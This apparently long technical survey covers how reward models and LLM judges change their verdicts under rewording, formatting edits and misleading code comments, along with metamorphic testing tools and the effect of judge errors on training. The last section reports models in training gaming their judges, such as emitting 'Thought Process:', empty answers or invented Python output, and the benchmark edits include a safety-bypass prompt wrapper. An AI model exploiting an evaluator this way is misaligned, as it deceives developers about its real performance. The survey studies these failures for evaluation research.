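A more artificial edit adds the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct Python program and "# good" to every line of an incorrect one. Python ignores comments, so both programs behave as before.

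The next table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the evaluators. Each edit counts equally in the average, although some apply to far fewer items than others.

| Evaluator | Natural variation | Templates | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 15 | 9 | 18 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 1 | −2 | 7 |
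| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (LLM judge) | 8 | 6 | 13 |

QRM looks the most robust partly because increases in its accuracy offset decreases. Adding a repeated phrase such as "and true is true" raised its accuracy from 71% to 83%, so at least 12% of its verdicts reversed.

The effects also vary widely within each group, which the averages do not show. For the first model in the table, typing errors from neighbouring keys lowered accuracy from 91% to 87%, but paraphrasing lowered it to 75%. Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, which a human reader would not notice, lowered accuracy from 90% to 59%.

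### Below chance

The largest falls came from the more artificial edits.

| Edit | Evaluator | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" comments on correct code, "good" comments on incorrect code | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
| The same comments | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 42% |
| Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 86% | 13% |
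| Request in a cipher that shifts each letter by two places | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Request wrapped in a prompt designed to bypass safety rules | Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B (LLM judge) | 91% | 8% |

The misleading comments pushed eight of the ten evaluators below 50%. Putting "# bad" on both programs had little effect on most of them, so the presence of comments alone did not cause the drop. The evaluators gave weight to the words "good" and "bad" even though they were false labels. Adding the misleading comments requires knowing which program is correct, so the result is better evidence of what an evaluator relies on than of how often it fails in ordinary use.

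In RewardBench, every correct maths solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can tell them apart by layout alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95% to 73%. Some of its original accuracy therefore came from recognising the layout. Not every model relied on this difference, and InternLM2-20B-Reward did as well after the swap as before.

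### Which falls are faults

The natural edits do not always preserve meaning. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked them by hand only on a small scale. In one of their examples, converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". The cipher partly tests whether a model can decode text. The printed instructions for its two-place version wrongly describe it as a shift of 13 places.

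Some edits may also justify a lower score. Ten quotation marks on each side of an answer make it look worse, but both answers get the same edit, so their ranking should stay the same. The study therefore mainly compares rankings.

Scores can shift a lot without changing the ranking, though. Suppose two answers score 0.8 and 0.7, and their paraphrases score 0.5 and 0.4. Ranking accuracy stays the same, but a third answer that scores 0.6 would lose to both originals and beat both paraphrases. When a developer picks the best of many drafts, the drafts are worded differently, so these shifts can decide which one wins. *reWordBench* usually edits both answers in the same way, so shared shifts cancel out and the benchmark may understate the problem. Training methods that use the score itself can also become unstable when it shifts.

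### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained it to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, as Pinneri and Louizos later did with safety judges. The training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where R is the model's score, x is the request, y is the answer, ỹ is its paraphrase and s is the human score. The first term penalises disagreement with people and the second, called a regularisation term, penalises inconsistency. The researchers set α to 10.

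They compared this with adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same human score. Suppose that score is 3. Under the simpler method, a model that scores the answer 2 and the paraphrase 4 has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as a model that scores both 2. With the regularisation term, the inconsistent model has a loss of 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 and the consistent one a loss of 1.

The table shows accuracy before and after the benchmark's edits. The last column gives the fall, in points, on all edits except paraphrasing.

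| Items | Standard model | Regularised model | Fall on other edits, standard to regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% to 78.3% | 90.5% to 82.6% | 15.9 to 8.3 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% to 54.1% | 66.4% to 57.7% | 17.1 to 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% to 75.3% | 78.9% to 73.1% | 9.1 to 5.8 |
| Code and maths | 86.6% to 65.9% | 84.9% to 69.1% | 21.9 to 16.6 |

The extra-examples method helped less than regularisation. Its overall fall on chat items was 12.2 points, compared with 7.9 for the regularised model and 15.3 for the standard one.

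The last column is the main evidence that the training carries over to edits the model never saw. Another test varied α and used an edit that puts the better answer before the request, with an instruction to ignore that answer. Accuracy fell less with larger α, even though this edit has little in common with paraphrasing.

However, the regularised model's accuracy falls less partly because it starts lower. On chat items, the fall shrank by 7.4 points, of which 3.1 came from lower accuracy on the original items and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the edited ones. On safety items, the regularised model was less accurate both before and after the edits, so its smaller fall was no improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. On the harder chat items, the fall on paraphrases hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

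Regularisation also helped the reward model choose answers. When each reward model selected the best of 64 drafts, or drafts for further training, an LLM judge preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same Llama model that wrote the training paraphrases, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

### Separating quality from surface features

A paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality as well as its wording. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues raise this objection in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) and propose another method, Crome, which uses two kinds of artificial training pairs.

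For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a request, such as factual accuracy or clarity, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. On its own, this training could lead the model to reward length, because a clearer answer is often longer.

The second kind guards against that by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. Two explanations of photosynthesis, one clear and one confusing, are equally useless as answers to a question about tax law, so the pair counts as a tie. If the reward model still scores the longer one higher, the training penalises the model. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which surface features the model has learned.

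If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

- −log σ(Δ) for a pair with a better answer, where Δ is the better answer's score minus the other's
- −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] for a tie

The tie loss is lowest when Δ is zero. Before training, the researchers keep only the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

*reWordBench* had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues recreated it with help from its authors and used 23 edits. Crome was the most accurate method on 21 of them, with an overall gain of up to 9.1%. They repeated the experiment using a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, to write the artificial answers, and the table gives the averages for that version. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

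| Training method | RewardBench | Recreated *reWordBench* | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 26% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 22% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20% |

Crome led RRM by 2.6 points before the edits and 3.2 after them, so most of its lead comes from better judgment in general, not from greater resistance to rewording. Its lead over standard training grew from 4.5 to 7.9 points, a clearer gain in robustness.

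Another kind of tie gave the highest accuracy on the edited items in *reWordBench*. For these pairs, a language model rewrites the worse answer so that its content matches the better one but its style stays the same. Ties made with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Ties made from simple paraphrases also improved on training without ties, but by less. The results can't be compared directly with those of Wu and colleagues, who used a different base model and different training data.

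### Newer reward models

The ten evaluators in *reWordBench* date from 2024. Skywork released a stronger second generation, Skywork-Reward-V2, in 2025, and several later tests include it.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 reward models on ten changes to requests and answers. They defined confidence as the sigmoid of the better answer's score minus the other answer's score. On chat items, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the average confidence of 20 models, and translating the answers lowered that of 22. Both changes affected both 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Maths and code items were much less sensitive. The results show that margins shrank but not how many verdicts reversed, because confidence can fall from 95% to 80% without changing which answer scores higher.

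In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had each model rank the same four answers under three wordings of the request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave the same complete ranking all three times in 58% of cases. This is a strict test, because four answers form six pairs and a change in any pair counts as a failure. If the six pairs were independent, about 9% of pairs would change across the three wordings, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 6% between any two wordings. That is similar to the effect of rewording on the LLM judges in JudgeSense.

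A larger model did not help when it had to rank all four answers at once. Qwen3-235B was about as accurate as the Skywork model on pairs of answers (69.8% against 70.0%), but its complete ranking stayed the same in only 16% of cases.

Deliberately chosen rewordings can also reverse Skywork-Reward-V2's preferences. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a procedure that finds the words with the most influence on a score, has GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the preference reverses. The study analyses pairs on which this succeeded, so it shows that such rewordings exist but not how common they are. For the two Skywork models, a correction that adjusts the score using the model's internal activations restored the right preference on 21% to 33% of the reworded safety pairs. The rate was 81% to 95% when the edit had instead added a sentence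 calling the worse answer safe and the better one harmful. A fixed phrase changes the activations in a more concentrated way than scattered rewording does.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which used a language model to paraphrase every answer. The accuracy of three Skywork-Reward-V2 models changed by only −2.1 to +0.8 points. This is reassuring for anyone who needs only average accuracy, but accuracy can stay about the same while many individual verdicts reverse. The largest model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8%, which could happen with anywhere from under 1% to about 75% of its verdicts reversing.

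The weakness therefore persists in newer models, but these tests can't show whether it has shrunk, because none of them includes flip rates for the edits used in *reWordBench*. Researchers are still working on repairs. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model to search for answers that it scores inconsistently, then retrain it on them, so that the training covers failures nobody listed in advance.

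## Metamorphic testing of automated judges

The swap test can expose a fault without anyone knowing which answer is better, because the winner should stay the same after the swap. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It suits automated evaluators because people often use them where correct verdicts are scarce or expensive to obtain.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for programs whose output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route back must have the same length. If the program reports 34 in one direction and 31 in the other, at least one answer is wrong.

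They also started from correct answers to find faults. Another of their programs skips a number each time it moves to the upper half of a list. It correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but searching for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, reveals the fault.

A metamorphic relation has a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

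Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

where f is the program, Rᵢ is the condition on the inputs and Rₒ is the condition on the outputs. For a judge, x₁ might be an answer and x₂ a paraphrase of it, with Rₒ requiring the same verdict for both.

In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for a correct program. A program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example that negating a number should not change its square. A program that returned a number's absolute value instead of its square would always pass that test but be wrong for most numbers.

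According to Cho and colleagues, the first papers to apply metamorphic testing to language appeared in 2018. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) organised such tests into a general procedure called CheckList. It combines simple cases with known answers, edits that should leave the output unchanged, and edits that should change it in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment score more positive by more than 0.1.

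In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service broke that rule on 34.6% of the tweets and Microsoft's on 0.8%. Replacing one place name with another changed Google's result on 20.8% of tweets. Those services are long out of date, but the tests still have the advantage of needing no labelled tweets. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

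### Invariance, direction and inversion

Let s(x) be the score that an evaluator gives to text x, v(x) its verdict, T an edit, and ε a tolerance for noise. Most tests of judges use one of these relations:

- **Invariance:** |s(T(x)) − s(x)| ≤ ε. Adding blank lines to an answer should not change its score for correctness.
- **Direction:** s(T(x)) ≥ s(x) − ε. Adding an insult to a comment should not lower its toxicity score.
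- **Inversion:** v(T(x)) ≠ v(x). Replacing the result of a correct calculation with a wrong one should change the verdict.

A judge that always answers "A" passes every invariance test on layout. A judge that gives every text the same score passes those tests and every direction test of the form above, because its score never moves in the wrong direction. Only a test that requires the verdict to change can expose such judges. The swap test does this for a judge that compares two answers, since the winning letter must change when the answers trade places. For a judge that scores one text at a time, the tester must edit the text in a way that changes the correct verdict.

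Inversion tests are also not enough on their own, because a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would pass all of them.

| Judge | Invariance tests passed | Inversion tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | 0% | 100% |
| Picks one of two verdicts at random | 50% | 50% |

The two pass rates average 50% for all three, so a single combined score would hide the difference between them. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of the two pass rates is possible, so a judge's pass rate on inversion can't be inferred from a high pass rate on invariance. Their own seven judges were stable under harmless edits but missed most of the meaningful ones.

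A graded version of the direction test also detects a judge whose scores never change. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) degrades aerial photographs in steps and measures the rank correlation between the severity of the degradation and the judge's scores. The correlation should be strong if the judge responds to the degradation and absent if it ignores the image, even if its scores are perfectly repeatable.

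### One test from start to finish

In a careful test by Chen and colleagues, the criterion was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. If the evidence supports the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin," removing "may" makes the claim too strong, so the verdict should reverse (an inversion relation). Changing the layout or the order of the clauses doesn't change the claim, so the verdict should stay the same (an invariance relation).

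A language model wrote the edits. A model from a different family then checked that each edit kept the facts the same, changed only the intended part of the claim and had a similar length. These checks removed 24.2% of the edits, mostly because of length.

Three annotators then read each remaining pair of sentences without knowing which was the original or what the edit was meant to do. They decided whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators saw the intended effect, and they dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. The judges came from a third group of model families, so that they would not also have a blind spot shared by the writer and the checker.

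The human check was essential. One type of edit was supposed to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning, and the model did this by adding phrases such as "as is well known" and "as is often observed". Each phrase asserts something the evidence doesn't contain, even though it looks like filler. In 31 of the 46 cases in the first batch, most annotators thought the edit had changed the strength of the claim, but the model acting as checker had approved all of them.

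Rewriting the generating model's instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a simple program that rejected a fixed list of phrases did, reducing the number to 5 of 46. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims, so the researchers excluded the padding edits from the results.

The next step is to measure the repeat baseline on both the original and edited texts. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring it through the same connection that the judge will use in practice.

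The tester runs the judges on the edited items only after this, then compares each verdict with the one for the original item. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the seven judges.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Edits annotated | Edits kept | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 32 | 31 | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | Yes | 35 | 33 | 37.9% |
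| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 58 | 48 | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | No | 23 | 22 | 8.4% |
| Changing the level of formality | No | 55 | 54 | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | No | 20 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Padding | No | 59 | 0 | – |

The judges missed almost four in five of the removed hedges. They detected 38.3% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases and 26.2% of those that made it more certain. All seven judges detected the first kind more often.

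Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56.1% of meaningful edits, the highest rate of any judge, and Llama 4 Scout responded to 9.3%, the lowest. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the least repeatable judge, with an agreement of only 0.41 between repeated grades. This noise could make it look more responsive than it is, because random changes also count as passes on an inversion test. But noise should affect harmless edits too, and those changed only 8.3% of its verdicts, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the 56.1%.

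One choice remains, which is how to average when some sentences have more edits than others. Chen and colleagues average within each sentence first:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ [1 if the verdict on edit j of sentence i differs from the original verdict, otherwise 0]

where n is the number of sentences and mᵢ is the number of edits of sentence i. Suppose a judge notices all four edits of one sentence and misses the only edit of another. Pooling the edits gives 80%, but this formula gives 50%. Pooling would let sentences full of hedges dominate the result, since they offer the most hedges to remove. For the same reason, the confidence interval should come from resampling whole sentences rather than single edits.

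### The Judge Reliability Harness

Few testers have time to build all this for every judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that automates much of it. The program loads a set of texts, uses a language model to generate and check edited versions, runs the judge on them, and reports how often the judge gave the expected verdict. A person can accept, correct or reject each edited text before the judge is run on it.

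The tests for ordinary answers include:

- rewriting the answer so that the correct label changes
- changing blank lines, spaces or indentation
- paraphrasing
- making the answer longer or shorter with the same content
- repeating the input unchanged
- generating new answers for each level of a grading scale

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the program edits the record of what the agent did to introduce or remove a violation of the grading rules.

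Dev and colleagues tried the software on four judges and four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on the other three benchmarks. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks for agents. The table shows the average share of expected verdicts.

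| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | 81.3%* |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 90.6% |

\* Claude Opus 4.5, because Sonnet's written reasoning on this benchmark often contradicted its score

Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, did best or tied for best on three benchmarks. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations that the software had introduced, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 transcripts that the software had corrected.

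These scores are not flip rates, because a judge that gives an essay a 4 every time, when the expected score is 5, fails every test on that essay without changing its verdict. The results for repeated inputs show why this distinction matters.

| Test, average of four judges | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input repeated unchanged | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changed (three tests) | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
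| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Correct label changed | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes lower reliability more than paraphrases do. On PERSUADE, however, the judges did no better on unchanged inputs than on inputs with a changed layout, so the low scores there are not evidence of a layout effect. On FORTRESS, paraphrases lowered reliability more than layout changes did. Only the HarmBench results fit the conclusion well.

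Most tests also used only about ten texts, so a single verdict moves a judge's score by about ten percentage points. If a judge gets 5 of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 19% to 81%, which makes the experiment more useful as a demonstration of the software than as a ranking of the judges.

The harness edits the answers but not the judge's instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests safety judges by changing the grading rules instead. It also proposes a "Judge Card", a short standard report that would list a judge's stability alongside its accuracy.

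### Writing the relations for each judge

The harness uses the same kinds of edit to test every judge, but the right metamorphic relation depends on the criterion. Adding relevant detail to a summary should raise its score for coverage and lower its score for concision. Layout doesn't affect a summary's faithfulness to its source, but it may affect how professional the summary looks.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, therefore had an AI agent write the relations. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, read the judge's instructions, its code and some sample texts. It then listed the abilities the judge needed and worked out how general requirements, such as robustness and calibration, applied to each. From these it wrote "recipes", each pairing a type of edit with its expected effect on the score, and generated test cases for every recipe.

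One recipe tests whether a toxicity judge recognises contempt expressed without swear words. The original text neutrally describes an energy assessment of a neighbourhood. The edited version adds that the local association functions at the level of a daycare room and that anything sent to it should have large print and pictures. The direction test given above applies, so the toxicity score must not fall by more than ε.

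A test case counts as valid only if it passes three checks:

- **Alignment:** the recipe and its expected effect fit the judge's criterion.
- **Realization:** the edited text contains the change that the recipe describes.
- **Applicability:** the expected effect holds for this particular text.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared their system with the Judge Reliability Harness on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both systems used Claude Opus 5 to generate tests, and nobody reviewed them by hand. A "family" in the table is a recipe with its test cases, and it counts as valid if at least six of ten sampled cases were valid.

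| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs of judge and recipe | 133 | 35 |
| Aligned pairs | 108 | 25 |
| Different aligned recipes | 108 | 7 |
| Valid families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |

The gap between 108 and seven recipes looks larger than the practical difference, because the harness reuses each of its recipes on several judges. Counted as pairs of judge and recipe, the comparison is 108 to 25. SANE's individual tests were no more reliable either. The probability that a candidate test was valid is the product of the pass rates on the three checks, each calculated among the tests that had passed the previous one:

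- SANE: 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57
- Judge Reliability Harness: 0.714 × 0.860 × 0.986 ≈ 0.61

SANE produces more kinds of test and covers more criteria than the harness. It found faults in all five judges, while the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. Its advantage shrinks under a stricter rule that requires all ten sampled cases to be valid. Under that rule, SANE had 22 valid families, 8 of which found a fault, and the harness had 14, 7 of which found a fault.

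The number of faults is also uncertain, because each judge scored each text only once and a single violation was enough to count a family as finding a fault. If noise alone pushed 5% of cases past the tolerance, a family of ten cases would show at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is also the share of SANE's valid families that found a fault. The true noise rate could be much lower. Rerunning the failed cases would show how many of the faults are real.

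A comparison with human labels provides better evidence. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked eleven models as judges of faithfulness by how many tests they passed, and again by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a collection with human labels. The rank correlation between the two was 0.852 with SANE's tests and 0.100 with the harness's. SANE had 165 valid faithfulness tests and the harness had 55, so part of the gap may reflect the number of tests rather than their quality. The comparison covers only faithfulness, one of the five criteria.

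No person checked whether the tests were valid. GPT-5.2 made each of the three decisions three times, and the majority answer counted. Repeating a decision reduces random mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The study by Chen and colleagues shows that such mistakes happen, since a model approved dozens of padding edits that most human readers rejected. A tester who can't have people check every edit could still have them check a sample of each type.

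### False alarms

A test fails when the relation does not hold, which can happen because the relation or the edit was wrong rather than because the judge made a mistake, as with JudgeSense's questions with opposite meanings. Cho and colleagues conducted the largest study of how often this happens. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for language tasks, and built 36 into a program called LLMORPH, which they used to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. These older models answered questions, classified sentiment and identified logical or factual relationships, so the exact rates may not carry over to current judges.

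On average, 18% of the tests failed, with rates from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The researchers read more than 900 of the failures and concluded that 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms.

The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. For example, an automatically generated typo turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question unclear. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The program sometimes failed to match two ways of saying "unknown", and it treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relationship to Charles I, although both are correct.

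Judges that choose from a fixed set of labels largely avoid the problem of comparing outputs. On the task where the models chose among three labels, none of the false alarms came from the comparison. Faulty edits remain a problem for every kind of judge, and whether an edit is faulty can depend on the output scale. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues suggest that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should leave the label "positive" unchanged. That is reasonable for a label, but the same edit should probably raise a numerical sentiment score.

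Repeating a failed test does not reveal a faulty edit. Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests until each had ten runs. Of the false alarms caused by faulty edits, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the failures identified as real faults. The same faulty edit is used in every run, so these false alarms look more dependable than the real faults. Reruns are useful against noise, and 38% of all failed tests failed in at most half their runs, but checking the edits requires reading them.

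False alarms matter less when checking whether a judge has become worse. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations written for the specific system and rerunning the same tests whenever the model or its prompt changes. If the edits stay the same, a sudden rise in the failure rate is a warning even if some of the failures are false alarms.

### Faults that labelled tests miss

The texts in the LLMORPH study already had correct labels, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two ways of testing. The table gives the approximate share of tests with each combination of results.

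| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

In the 11% of cases where the original answer was correct but the relation failed, a labelled test of the original would have found no error. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o was given the information that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to say which features glaciers form, using only that information. It correctly answered "unknown". After the program added spaces to the text, the model answered "cirque". Some of the 11% must be false alarms, but the example shows that a correct answer can depend on irrelevant details of the input.

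In 27% of cases, the model was wrong about the original text but its answer to the edited text still satisfied the relation, so the test missed the error. By these figures, about a third of the tests that passed (27 of 80) started from a wrong answer. The relation broke in only 27% of cases with a wrong original answer, compared with 17% of cases with a correct one, so a single failed test is a weak sign that the original answer was wrong.

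### What a pass cannot show

A judge that makes the same mistake before and after an edit passes an invariance test. Inversion tests catch some of these mistakes, but a judge that gets both the original and the edited verdict backwards still passes, because its verdict changes as the test expects. A few items with known answers, like the simple cases in CheckList, would catch a judge with reversed labels.

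Passing is also weak evidence of how a judge handles edits that nobody tried. The most common relation in the collection by Cho and colleagues requires the output to stay the same, so a judge could pass many published tests and still miss changes that should alter its verdict.

The number of tests limits the conclusion as well. If a judge passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

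1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 26% for ten tests and 1% for three hundred. Ten edits of one text are not ten independent tests, so the number that counts is usually closer to the number of original texts. Even three hundred passes apply only to texts like those in the test. A judge of short, tidy answers could still fail on long or badly formatted ones.

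## What reversals do to training, rankings and safety decisions

The damage from a reversed verdict depends on how people use the verdict. Developers train models on verdicts, researchers average them into rankings, and safety teams compare them with a pass mark. In most of these uses, random reversals do less damage than reversals that follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic reversals

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a judge's label reverses at random with probability r. The label then favours A with probability

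p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = 0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2r)

At r = 0.2, a true preference of 0.60 for A becomes 0.56, which still favors A, as it would for any r below 0.5. But the distance from 0.5 has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06, so detecting the preference with the same confidence takes about (0.10/0.06)² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels.

Now suppose that B is 0.3 points worse than A on the judge's scale but has a layout that adds 0.5 to its score. B wins by 0.2 every time, and more labels only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A model trained on these labels learns to use the layout.

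"Random" here means unrelated to the content of the answers, not unrepeatable. A judge with a repeat baseline of zero can still make random errors if those errors favour no particular kind of answer. Whether a fault is random can also depend on the setup. Position bias, for example, is random if a script shuffles the answers but systematic if the new model's answer always comes first.

### Preference labels

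Many developers train chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. An LLM judge often chooses which answer is preferred. In UltraFeedback, a collection scored by GPT-4, human agreement was only 59% to 68%, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), and GPT-4 often gave both answers the same score.

*RE-PO* (2025) describes a suspect label in a real preference dataset. The task was to classify a text by giving only a number from 1 to 14. The answer labelled as better began with the correct number, 13, but then added a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The RE-PO method estimates how likely each label is to be right and gives doubtful ones less weight. It estimated that this label had about a 4% chance of being right.

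Removing doubtful labels seems to improve training. *When Data is the Algorithm* compared Llama and Qwen models trained on several datasets with and without the pairs that a separate reward model ranked in the opposite order. The models trained on the filtered data did better on almost all benchmarks. This suggests that wrong labels do harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from random or systematic errors. The filter also keeps a wrong label when the reward model makes the same error, for example because both evaluators favor headings.

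Another filter discards pairs of answers when the judge's own estimates of which is better disagree. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model judges each pair under four prompts (two wordings, each with both answer orders) and averages the results. The pair enters the training data only if this average agrees with the model's other internal estimates.

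### Rewards during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the evaluator gives a reward of 1 or 0, accepts wrong answers with probability f and rejects correct ones with probability g. A correct answer earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f, so the gap is

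J = 1 − f − g

If both error rates equal r, J is 1 − 2r, the same factor as for preference labels. In theory, random errors slow learning while J is positive, stop it when J is zero and reverse it when J is negative.

Experimental results partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, mostly for maths and code. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark even with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions (J = 0.2). Without errors, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

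In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check, and added errors to the program's verdicts. In the runs that Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy reached 85.6% with correct verdicts.

| Error added | Result |
|---|---|
| Random acceptance of wrong answers or rejection of correct ones | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
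| Rejection of correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Acceptance of any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stuck at 64.3% |
| Acceptance of any answer containing "python" | Accuracy of 0.6% |

With the first keyword, the model began its answers with "Certainly" and still did mostly correct arithmetic. With the second, it wrote Python-like code and invented the output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

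C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the answers y that contain the trigger t

Here A\*(y) measures how far the answer's correct reward is above or below its group's average. If answers with the trigger are usually worse than the others and already common, rewarding them makes the model collapse. If they are usually worse but rare, the trigger tends to disappear during training. If they are usually better, the model stops improving early because nearly every answer already earns the full reward.

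The overall error rate did not predict the outcome well. Accepting answers that were slightly too high or too low made accuracy level off early. Accepting errors in only one direction led to fewer mistakes at the start but worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The same thing happens with real LLM judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that approved answers opening with stock phrases. After a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Of the criteria that a weak judge newly credited in a medical experiment, the share that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training.

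Models do not learn to exploit every weakness in a judge during training, though. When researchers built eight biases into judges, models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two.

### Training with more and less consistent judges

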